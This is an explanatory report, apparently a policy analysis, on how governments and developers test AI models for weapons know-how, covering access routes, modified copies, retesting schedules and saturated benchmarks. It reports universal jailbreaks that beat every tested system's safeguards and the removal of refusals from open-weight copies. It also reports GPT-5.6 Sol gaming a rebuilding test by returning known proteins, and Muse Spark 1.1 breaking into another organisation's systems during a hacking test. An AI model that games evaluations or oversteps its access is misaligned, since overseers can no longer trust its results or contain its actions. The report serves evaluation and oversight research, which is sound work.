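UK AISI's testers also pose as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. According to UK AISI, the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

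Some systems had become much harder to attack. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards on one leading system but more than seven hours to defeat those on another released six months later. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, so these figures don't measure how well the same systems would block questions about other weapons. Safeguards on open-weight models had improved much less, because users can switch them off.

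Seven hours is a real obstacle to a casual user, but perhaps not to a group that has spent months planning an attack. The figure is the time needed to get the model to comply, and CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 also measured compliance. UK AISI warns that compliance alone does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Newer British work

UK AISI said it planned regular editions of the report, but its publications list, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes no second one. UK AISI's newest biology results are about specialised AI programs that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers keep these programs private or limit who can use them, but that protection would be weaker if an ordinary coding model could rebuild a program from a published paper.

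*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by UK AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether models could rebuild selected functions of three tools. The researchers gave each model training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip and either the summary or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. They then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance.

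The models did well on the two simpler tools. All four matched or came within about 2% of the original's score for a private tool that designs molecules. For a well-known protein design tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score when it had the full paper. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 92.0%. The average attempt on either tool cost less than $20.

No model clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the tool's score, but it had returned a list of known protein structures instead of building a program to generate new ones. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% and produced proteins that were much less varied in form than the original tool's.

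A model could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could focus on the one measure that was scored. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that the models remembered parts of the public tools from their training. Memory is less likely to explain the scores for the private tool, because its code was not public, although its paper was.

The study measures skill at building research software, so it does not show that the models could design a weapon or that a rebuilt tool would help someone design one. It does give developers reason to doubt that keeping a tool's code private will be enough. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. Refusals can thus leave a leading model out of an ability test, even when the test uses ordinary scientific tools.

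On the same day in October, UK AISI announced a study of another way to protect open-weight protein models, by leaving certain data out of their training. The study found that this worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training might undo the protection.

### What each report covers

The table shows which weapon types each report covers. "None" means the published findings do not identify a test for any of the four types.

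| Report | Date | Weapon types | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on several leading models | May 2024 | Chemical and biological | Ability; safeguards in general |
| CAISI on three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | None | General ability and safeguards |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None | General ability |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues on o1 | December 2025 | Biological, through a harmless task | Uplift |
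| UK AISI on more than 30 systems | December 2025 | Chemical and biological | Ability and uplift; safeguards for biology |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | General ability |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Biological | Safeguards |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None (hacking only) | Ability and safeguards |
| Muthupandiyan and colleagues on four coding models | October 2026 | Biological, through research tools | Ability |

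Only the British reports cover chemistry, although the American centre's remit includes chemical weapons. None of the American reports on Chinese models measures a model's knowledge of any of the four weapon types.

### Nuclear and radiological tests

None of the reports in the table gives a nuclear or radiological result. UK AISI lists chemistry and biology among the subjects it tests, but not nuclear or radiological topics.

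In the United States, the public accounts of the NNSA's tests of Claude give figures only for Anthropic's filter, not for Claude's nuclear weapons knowledge. They contain no separate finding about radiological weapons.

The lack of a published score is weak evidence about the risk, because the government could have reason to keep either a reassuring or an alarming result secret.

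## Which models and versions do the tests reach?

Government testers can examine any model whose weights are online and the closed models of companies that agree to help. They can test other closed models only as ordinary customers. Even a thorough test covers just one version of a model, while the public may be running hundreds of altered copies. Question-and-answer tests largely miss specialised biology models, which produce designs instead of explanations.

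### Three routes to a model

A tester can get a model from its developer under an agreement, use it through an ordinary account, or download it.

| Route | Does the developer have to agree? | What testers get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes | Models before release, often with weaker safeguards | The developer can decline |
| Ordinary account | No, beyond its usual terms of use | The product as customers get it | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
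| Download | No | Weights that testers can run and alter in private | Works only for open-weight models |

Agreements give testers the most access to a closed model, but the access varies. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers "frequently" gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, which suggests that for some evaluations the centre had only the ordinary version.

Testers who download a model can keep their questions secret, because nothing leaves their own computers. The files also stay the same, so another team can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. Even a cooperative company cannot easily match these advantages. The main drawback is that the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an ordinary office has. Zhang adds that access comes in degrees. Some developers release weights only to people who meet certain conditions, and licences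 differ in what they allow.

### Which developers have no agreement?

By May 2026 CAISI had public agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models too, according to a New York Times report relayed by Reuters in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described Meta as the only major American developer without a formal agreement and called the negotiations tense. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, gave a more hopeful account. As far as is publicly known, Meta has still not signed.

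Whether Meta is the only major developer without a public agreement with the centre depends on which companies count as major. Amazon and Nvidia also build large models and have no such agreement. The same is true of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and of the French company Mistral.

The lack of an agreement matters less for companies that publish their weights. CAISI could test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without asking the company, though only after the public had it. Government testers have the least access to closed models from companies with no agreement, such as Amazon's Nova Premier. Meta has moved towards this group. It posted Llama 4 for download, but its newer Muse Spark is closed, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes how the company keeps the weights secure.

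Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House has since said the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors could check Meta's models independently to some extent, but a private auditor could not normally judge an answer about nuclear weapon design as the NNSA can.

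The NSA would not tell DiMolfetta which companies take part in its testing programme, so the government may also have unannounced access to models. If a company has no public agreement, outsiders have good reason not to count on its models being tested, but less reason to conclude that no official has tested them.

### What can testers learn from an ordinary account?

Anyone can pay for a subscription and ask questions, as GAO's investigators did. This is the most realistic way to test safeguards, because the tester faces the same filters, refusals and account checks as a person with bad intentions. It also works on every product on sale, whether or not its developer supports government testing.

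An ordinary account is much less useful for measuring ability. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 60. It can answer at least 30, but might be able to answer as many as 90. With the safeguards switched off, a tester could find out where in that range the model falls. An ordinary account only lets the tester rephrase the refused questions, so the result depends partly on how good the tester is at getting round refusals.

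A dangerous answer obtained through an ordinary account proves that the model has the knowledge and that the safeguards let it through. A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked against that request. The tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, and the company may change either one the next day.

Testers also cannot use secret questions, because the company would see them. The company could notice an unusual run of questions about pathogens and close the account. This would suggest that the safeguards work, but it would end the test.

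Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that when evaluators rely on companies' own interfaces, the developers who are easiest to audit can influence what evaluators examine and how. An agreement with the developer reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the developer still decides which version to hand over. When testers download a model, they decide which files to run and how.

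### One name, many systems

One model name can quickly come to cover several systems, as Meta's Muse Spark did. Meta tested the original model, including for chemical and biological threats, before and after adding protections. It then released a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the tests that the company considered most relevant to this variant, not all those it ran on the original. Muse Spark 1.1 has its own report, but some of its tests were new, so readers may not be able to compare the results with those for version 1.0.

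Meta's choices are reasonable, because repeating every test for every variant would use a great deal of expert time to confirm what the company already knew. But someone who reads that "Muse Spark" passed a biology test needs to know which variant was tested and whether its protections were on.

In the summer of 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking test because an outside testing firm had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The incident led US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to ask Meta's chief executive in a letter whether the tested model differed in ability or training from those available to the public, and how the safety controls on Meta's internal models differ from those that customers get. These questions also apply to tests for weapons know-how. The public product may be safer than a test of a version without safeguards suggests.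 But if testers used the public product, a thief who stole the weights might get more out of the model than they did.

Many people run compressed copies of open-weight models to save memory, but testing a compressed copy may understate what the full model can do. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, which was the right choice for describing Z.ai's own service but perhaps not for describing the most capable version available.

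Tools can make a product more capable than the model alone. Developers often add them after a product's release without changing the model's name, and customers can connect their own. The earlier test results are then still accurate for the model, but they are less informative about what people can do with the product.

### Copies that other people have changed

Once developers publish a model's weights, other people start to change it. They may compress it, train it for a new language or for medical work, or combine it with another model. The results are called derivatives. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the site's users had made more than 500 derivatives of the model. People had downloaded these 2.5 million times, about five times as often as the original.

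No government could test them all thoroughly. CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations in the 20 months after its first agreements, or about two a month. At that rate, testing the first week's derivatives of this one model would take more than 20 years. Automated benchmarks are much quicker, and most derivatives probably add no danger. But testers cannot always tell from the outside which ones add danger, and the count of derivatives leaves out copies that people altered and kept private.

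Some changes make a copy of a model more dangerous than the original. Zhang notes that people with bad intentions can remove a model's refusals and secretly teach it harmful skills. A safeguard test of the original therefore does not apply to modified copies.

A capability test of the original model stays useful longer. If testers measured the model's knowledge with its refusals removed, the result also applies to any copy changed only by removing the refusals. It doesn't apply to a copy that someone has trained further on biology or chemistry, because that training may have added to the model's knowledge.

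Developers can try to anticipate such changes. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it assessed what people could achieve by tampering with the model. In that assessment, the model scored just behind the company's best closed model on practical biology problems. Zhang adds that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about as well, and that the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so could add to the biological abilities of open-weight models.

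A test like this covers many possible derivatives at once, provided the testers try at least as hard as later users will. That is hard to do because a developer has only a few weeks or months before release, while other people can keep working on the model for years, with new data and better methods.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This spares thousands of small companies and hobbyists from paperwork meant for large developers. But removing a model's refusals, the change that matters most for safeguards, can take far less computing power than that, so it normally doesn't trigger those duties.

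### Specialised biology models

Scientists also use AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences or the shapes of molecules. They use these models to predict how a protein will fold or to design a new one. The models help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help a skilled person make something harmful.

Most of the tests that governments have described would miss this risk. Many protein models can produce designs but cannot answer a written question about a failed experiment, so they cannot take the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers have to judge the designs instead, either with other software, which may be wrong, or by making them in a laboratory. Making dangerous designs could be unlawful or look like a weapons programme.

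The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment that found a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A filter that checks conversations is little use for a program that many scientists download and run on their own computers.

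Specialised models mainly help people who already know a lot. A novice would not know what to ask a protein design tool for, or what to do with the string of letters it returned. A government mainly concerned with untrained people therefore has less reason to worry about specialised models than about chatbots, while one concerned with well-funded groups that employ scientists has more.

General models are starting to blur this difference, because a chatbot with access to specialist software could choose the settings, run the program and explain the output. UK AISI's rebuilding study also found that general coding models could match two simpler tools by working from their published descriptions. Testing the chatbot or the biology tool alone would not show what someone could do with both. No government report published so far measures how much such a combination helps a person.

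There is also no public sign that anyone has tested Meta's Muse Spark for nuclear weapons know-how. Meta's two later Muse Spark reports divide severe risks into chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of human control over AI, with no heading for nuclear or radiological weapons. Meta has no public agreement with the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the only public accounts of NNSA tests of a company's closed model concern Claude.

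### Which models should come first?

Testers cannot examine every model, and the most common proposal is to start with the largest, measured by the number of computing operations used to train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs closer scrutiny, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

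A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin training a model, and officials do not have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Larger models have also tended to be more capable across many subjects, including science.

Gupta and Reddie argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Biden's order addressed effects, such as making it easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, but it covered models based on their size. Gupta and Reddie say such rules miss small systems built for one task and also catch large models that have little to do with weapons. They cite Ukraine's forces, which use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips about 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's leading products.

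Those examples show that a small model can be very useful for a narrow military purpose, but not that a small biology model is dangerous, since a model that recognises targets has little in common with one that designs proteins. A small model can still be very useful for a narrow purpose in biology, because a model trained only on proteins doesn't use computing power to learn to write essays or computer code.

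Biden's order set a second threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This would have covered some large biology models that the main threshold missed, but not smaller ones. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can add a model below the Act's threshold to the high-risk group, for reasons such as how many people use it. But these rules apply only to general-purpose models, and a model that only designs proteins would probably not count as one.

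The alternative is to choose models by what they can do. Executive Order 14409 does this for hacking, using a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for closer examination. Gupta and Reddie propose a broader standard, which would treat a system as a weapons concern if someone intends to use it for harm or if it has shown that it can cause harm. They want regularly updated tests to supply the evidence.

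This is closer to what governments care about, but officials have to test a model before they know whether it deserves a test. A quick first test makes that practical, though it will miss abilities it doesn't cover. A hacking benchmark, for example, can't assess a protein model. Gupta and Reddie's definition could also be too broad, because it would include any system that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer intended, and that might cover some legitimate research tools.

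Zhang advises test designers to state what kind of attacker a test assumes. That assumption also affects which models should be tested first. A government worried about a lone novice would begin with the most popular chatbots, with their safeguards on, while one worried about a trained team would give more attention to altered open-weight models and specialised biology tools.

Each of these methods leaves some models out. A published threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Governments can cover more models by using more than one criterion, as the AI Act does, but each added criterion leaves more models for the same small number of experts to test.

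## How often must models be tested again?

No government has published a fixed interval for retesting AI models for weapons know-how. The American deadlines made public so far cover a model's first test, and President Trump has withdrawn the only ones that concerned nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, however, agree to reassess a model before they change it, when they learn that its risks have changed, and in many cases every six months. Repeat tests matter because a model can become more useful to an attacker without a new release.

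### The American deadlines

Biden's 2024 memorandum set no deadline for testing a model a second time. It gave the NNSA 30 days to complete a first evaluation of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge, starting when the agency received the model at a suitable level of classification. It set no deadline for obtaining the model, so if a company took three months after release to place a copy in a secure facility, the NNSA could finish four months after release and still meet its deadline.

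Agencies then had another 30 days to share their results with the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Energy Department also had to summarise its evaluations for the President at least once a year, but this did not require it to test any model more than once. The first summary was due by 21 July 2025. Trump withdrew the memorandum on 5 June 2026, before a second summary was due.

Executive Order 14409 instead gives the government up to 30 days of access to a qualifying model before a participating developer releases it to other trusted partners. The 30 days are a limit on this early access, not a deadline for finishing tests. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains no instruction for developers to resubmit a model after an update. Because models qualify based on their hacking skill, an update that improved only a model's knowledge of biology would not bring it under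 the order.

The unpublished framework for carrying out the order might cover model updates. But in October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was unclear which models the framework covers.

### What sets off a new assessment in Europe

The EU's rules are much more detailed about what happens after release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers do the assessments themselves and send their reports to the EU's AI Office.

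A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, and better testing methods.

A developer that changes its model on purpose has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For other changes, such as an incident, the code calls only for an update "within a reasonable amount of time". Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at points they choose in advance. These points could be dates, stages of training or changes in who can use the model.

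Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being "similarly safe or safer".

A new report does not always require a new weapons test, because developers may reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. The six-month rule stops applying once a model is no longer among its developer's most capable models. An older model could then stay on sale for years and be reassessed only if the developer noticed a reason to.

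### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, follows the EU code closely but uses weaker wording in places. The code requires a new report every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether one is necessary. The code excuses developers whose models have not changed, but OpenAI excuses itself if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The code also requires lighter tests at the chosen points, which OpenAI says only that it "may" run.

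The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI's full rules could be stricter. They may also change, since the company said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules after an incident involving Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, rather than with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy also sets a 30-day deadline for analysing some models that only Anthropic's staff use. That deadline covers the risks that a model might act against its developers' wishes or automate research, but not the risk that it might help with chemical or biological weapons.

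Both companies' schedules are more useful for biology and chemistry than for nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none specifically for nuclear or radiological ones. Repeat tests for nuclear know-how therefore depend mainly on the NNSA, which no longer has a public deadline.

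### Can testers keep up with new releases?

A developer that released four models in seven weeks would average about two and a half a month. Up to May 2026, CAISI completed an average of about two evaluations a month for all developers combined.

A team that spent 30 days testing each of the four models in turn would need 120 days and would finish the last one about ten weeks after its release. To finish testing each model within 30 days of its release, the team would have to work on two or three at once for much of the time.

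These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because computers can run benchmarks on several models at once, and two models from the same family may be similar enough to share some results. Expert red-teaming is harder to speed up. Amazon's small exercise on Nova Premier needed 360 expert assessments of the model's answers in biology alone. Repeating it every six months would take 720 assessments a year for one model, and repeating it monthly would take 4,320.

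Trials with people take longer still. The laboratory trial that found no clear benefit from AI gave its participants eight weeks, which is too long for a 30-day deadline. A developer that released four models every seven weeks would have released four more before the participants finished. A short deadline therefore favours benchmarks and red-teaming over the trials that best show whether a model helps people.

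### How long did the test of GLM-5.2 take?

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of how long testing takes when the government does not have to wait for a developer's permission. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its report 8 July, 22 days later. But the report also gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so CAISI may have finished it 31 days or more after the release.

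CAISI most likely finished most of the work by 8 July and made small changes before NIST published the report on 17 July. If so, the centre needed about three weeks to test the model and write up the results, and the public waited a month to read them. Under a 30-day limit like the NNSA's, the centre would have been about a week early if judged by 8 July, or a day late if judged by 17 July. The earlier date is the fairer comparison because the NNSA's limit applied to completing a test.

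During those weeks, anyone could download the full model, run it privately and remove its refusals, including people who wanted to misuse it. Z.ai had published its own scores for coding and other general skills, but nothing on safeguards. People deciding whether to use the model had no government finding to consult.

### What can change without a new release?

A company can retrain a closed model without renaming it, or change its filters or the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. An outside tester who gets a refusal in March and a full answer in May may not know which of these changed, or whether any did, since models can answer the same question differently each time.

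People can also get better results from a model that has not changed. A model that failed a statistics exam last year might pass it today if its user connects it to a program that does the calculations. Researchers find better ways to ask questions, and users can give a model more computing power for each answer. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single test as a minimum estimate of a model's ability.

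Other people can change an open-weight model too, for example by fine-tuning a copy, which means training it a little further on material they choose. The copy may appear months after testers finished with the original, and it may contain knowledge the original lacked. Biden wanted the NNSA's tests to include fine-tuning, which would give some warning of what later copies might do, but he did not ask the agency to retest a model when important new copies appeared.

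### Three ways to decide when to retest

Testers can repeat their work on fixed dates, at every release, or when they see evidence that something has changed. The table compares these schedules.

| When to test | Published example | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | The EU code's six-monthly reports | Repeating work on models that have not changed | Changes between dates |
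| At each release | The EU code's assessment before a model goes on sale | Sudden heavy workloads when several models arrive together | New tools, new copies and unannounced updates |
| On evidence of change | The EU code's and OpenAI's rules on material changes | Watching models all the time | Changes that nobody notices or reports |

Fixed test dates are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a report is late, but the interval is hard to choose. If changes to a model come at random times, a test every six months leaves each change unexamined for three months on average and almost six at worst. Monthly tests would cut the average to about two weeks but take six times as much work.

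Testing at each release focuses effort on the points when large changes are most likely, and it is the only one of these schedules that reliably produces a result before the public gets a new model. But it depends on what counts as a release, because one developer could change a model as much through ten small updates under the same name as another does with one new model. Under the EU code, the criterion is whether a change is material, whatever the developer calls it.

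Retesting models when there is evidence of a change uses experts' time most efficiently, since they can skip unchanged models and quickly retest those that have gained a new skill. Under the EU code and OpenAI's framework, however, the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter. The developer knows the most about its model, but a new assessment costs it money and may delay a product. A government cannot easily check that decision for a closed model. For an open-weight model, it can look for new copies online, but it won't see private ones.

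The EU code uses all three schedules because each can reveal changes that the others miss. A six-monthly report might reveal several small updates that together matter, and a serious incident can trigger a new assessment long before the next report is due. Samwald and colleagues also let developers use simple automated tests to decide when a full assessment is needed, which reserves scarce experts for the models most likely to have changed. The main weakness is that the simple tests may miss important changes. A benchmark of written questions could show no difference after a developer gives its model software that makes it much better at practical work.

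No published American rule combines these schedules for weapons know-how. In practice, the NNSA has repeated its tests on successive Claude models, but its publications don't show whether it also retests older ones.

### Why delay costs more with open weights

A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model the same day testers find a serious problem, so a problem found three weeks after release exposes the public to about three weeks of risk. With an open-weight model, the risk continues in every copy people have already downloaded. DeepSeek's R1 spread so quickly that even a seven-day test would have finished too late to stop it.

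Once a model's weights are online, a few more days of testing may make little difference. Whether CAISI took 22 or 31 days to test GLM-5.2 mattered much less than the fact that both dates came after the release. A late result can still help officials decide where to tighten controls on materials and equipment, and give them warning of what the developer's next model might do.

A test result is most useful if it arrives while the developer can still keep the weights private. The result of the British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills came in time because Moonshot AI offered the model as a service before releasing the weights. The EU code requires signatories to finish their assessment before releasing a model, whether or not they plan to publish its weights.

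Retesting an open-weight model can reveal that new tools have made it more dangerous, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. The first test therefore has to allow for improvements that people may make over several years. With a closed model, the developer can wait for evidence of those improvements and then restrict the model if necessary.

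## Why do the tests go out of date?

A test of weapons know-how can stop working as models and their uses change. Models may improve until they all score near the top. They may have seen the answers in training, so their scores overstate what they can do. People may also start using models in ways the test doesn't cover, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools. Testers can keep questions secret, replace them or write harder ones, but this takes time from scarce experts and can make results harder to check or compare.

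### When every model gets top marks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the top, and to one another, that chance could explain the differences. GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is more or less saturated. In July 2026, CAISI reported that five models scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on it, and two equally good models could differ by about five points by chance alone. The same five models scored between 42% and 80% on PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote.

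Models have also come to score highly on tests closer to weapons. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the same rise across most published multiple-choice tests of risky biology, where models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but soon came close to full marks.

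The Virology Capabilities Test has lasted longer. The best model scored 43.8% in 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio, which helped write the test, measured 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and around September Anthropic measured 58% for its Claude Mythos 5.1. Scores can still rise by more than 40 points, but ranking models against virologists can't show further improvement, because GPT-5.5 already did better than every virologist who took the test.

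| Test | Human experts | Models | Date of model or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 60% | About 87% (o1) | 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | Not in CAISI's report | 90.4% to 95.5% (five models) | July 2026 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% on average | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) | April 2026 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% on average | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | About September 2026 |

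A low score does not prove that a test is still hard enough to measure improvement, because filters can hide what a model knows. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond in a test by the company Vals AI when a weaker Claude model answered the questions that Anthropic's filters had blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the score fell to 56% when Vals counted the blocked questions as failures.

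In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks on all kinds of subjects as highly or very highly saturated. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or above counts as high.

The count of 29 depends a lot on how the paper estimates chance. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions is treated as if it had 20. For CAISI's five scores on GPQA Diamond, which has about 200 questions, this gives an index of about 0.75. If every question counted in full, the index would be about 0.02, which is low. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure. The finding that shorter tests are more saturated is firmer, and it matters here because tests of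 weapons know-how tend to be short.

When a test with sound questions saturates, the top marks show that models have mastered what it covers, which is an important finding for a weapons test. But the test can no longer provide evidence that models are safe, or show whether the next one is slightly or far more dangerous. Anthropic set a score of 0.80 as the level worth noting on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company already assumes that its leading models may significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and a score of 0.95 from the next model would not change that assumption.

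### When the questions leak

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them, and its score will then partly measure memory.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data through the company's own training choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic had said that it trained the model only on the public practice questions, but it had also used the public test questions. The published scores were still usable because they came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

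Leakage of test questions into training data is harder to establish from outside. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer could have trained on. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could the choice of tasks.

CAISI's own scores show why such gaps can mislead. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 19 points on PortBench. But the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in points when scores are already high, and Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. If the public questions had leaked, they helped both models about equally.

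A published weapons test can also make a model look safer than it is. Chan and colleagues describe a way to make models forget hazardous knowledge, which lowered scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy while leaving general ability largely intact. That may be a gain in safety, but they also warn that developers can train for a test rather than for the ability behind it. If a developer trained its model to fail the published questions, the model might still have nearly all the knowledge those questions were meant to represent.

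### When the danger moves

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test is about one failed experiment. Making a weapon takes a long series of tasks, many of which can fail, so Anthropic now concentrates on whether a model can help with the whole series.

A model's test scores can differ widely from the practical help it gives. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, more than twice the experts' average. Yet when biology experts tried to use it to plan an attack, they gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Claude model the top mark, for insight comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The reviewers found guessed figures and quantities that were wrong by a factor of about ten, and people who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry the mistakes forward. The panel was small and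 its judgements varied. Two chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents, giving them software tools and having them work through a task step by step, because people now rarely use a model without web search or other tools. Each task represents one stage of a longer process, so the combined results give some idea of how far a model could get. SecureBio's newer ABLE benchmark has nine tasks in which a model uses specialised protein-design software.

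Agent tests tend to provoke refusals. GPT-5.5 answered every question on the Virology Capabilities Test but refused so many ABLE tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. SecureBio had a version with the external filters off, but the model had still learned in training to refuse.

Testing the model without its user may also become less informative. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe's July 2026 post on leaving as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that scientists and models increasingly produce knowledge together, and that measuring the model alone can mislead. An exercise in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 fits this view. Biologists paired with specialists in using AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine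 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise does not measure how much the model contributed.

### Can testers write harder questions?

Testers can respond to saturation by writing harder questions, but models already get about half the marks on one test that nearly every expert fails. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and human experts score under 15%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 53%, and the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63% on the questions it did not refuse.

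Donoughe points out that experts write the questions and answers for these tests, so they can't mark a model once it knows more than they do. SecureBio is working on a way round this, which is to have models predict the results of original experiments and then compare the predictions with the actual results.

Checking a model's answers by experiment removes the need for an expert who knows the answer, but somebody has to run the experiment. Donoughe concedes that the method does not work for new ideas or for judgements about which research to pursue, since their value may take years to show. The method is even harder to use for weapons, because the most relevant experiments may be illegal.

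Agent tasks are another way to make tests harder, but models have been catching up on those too. In the same post, Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller says that leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on ABC-Bench, where the biologists averaged 24%. In a laboratory check, a robot joined pieces of DNA by following instructions that a model had written. That is better evidence than a written answer, though it covers only one stage of a long process.

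### Can testers replace the questions?

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly, rotating hidden sets of questions and deciding in advance when to retire a test. In practice, tests seem to be replaced when somebody notices a problem. SecureBio said in July 2026 that a successor to the Virology Capabilities Test would come out soon, a little over a year after the original. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. The marking can pass designs that would fail in a laboratory and reject some that might succeed.

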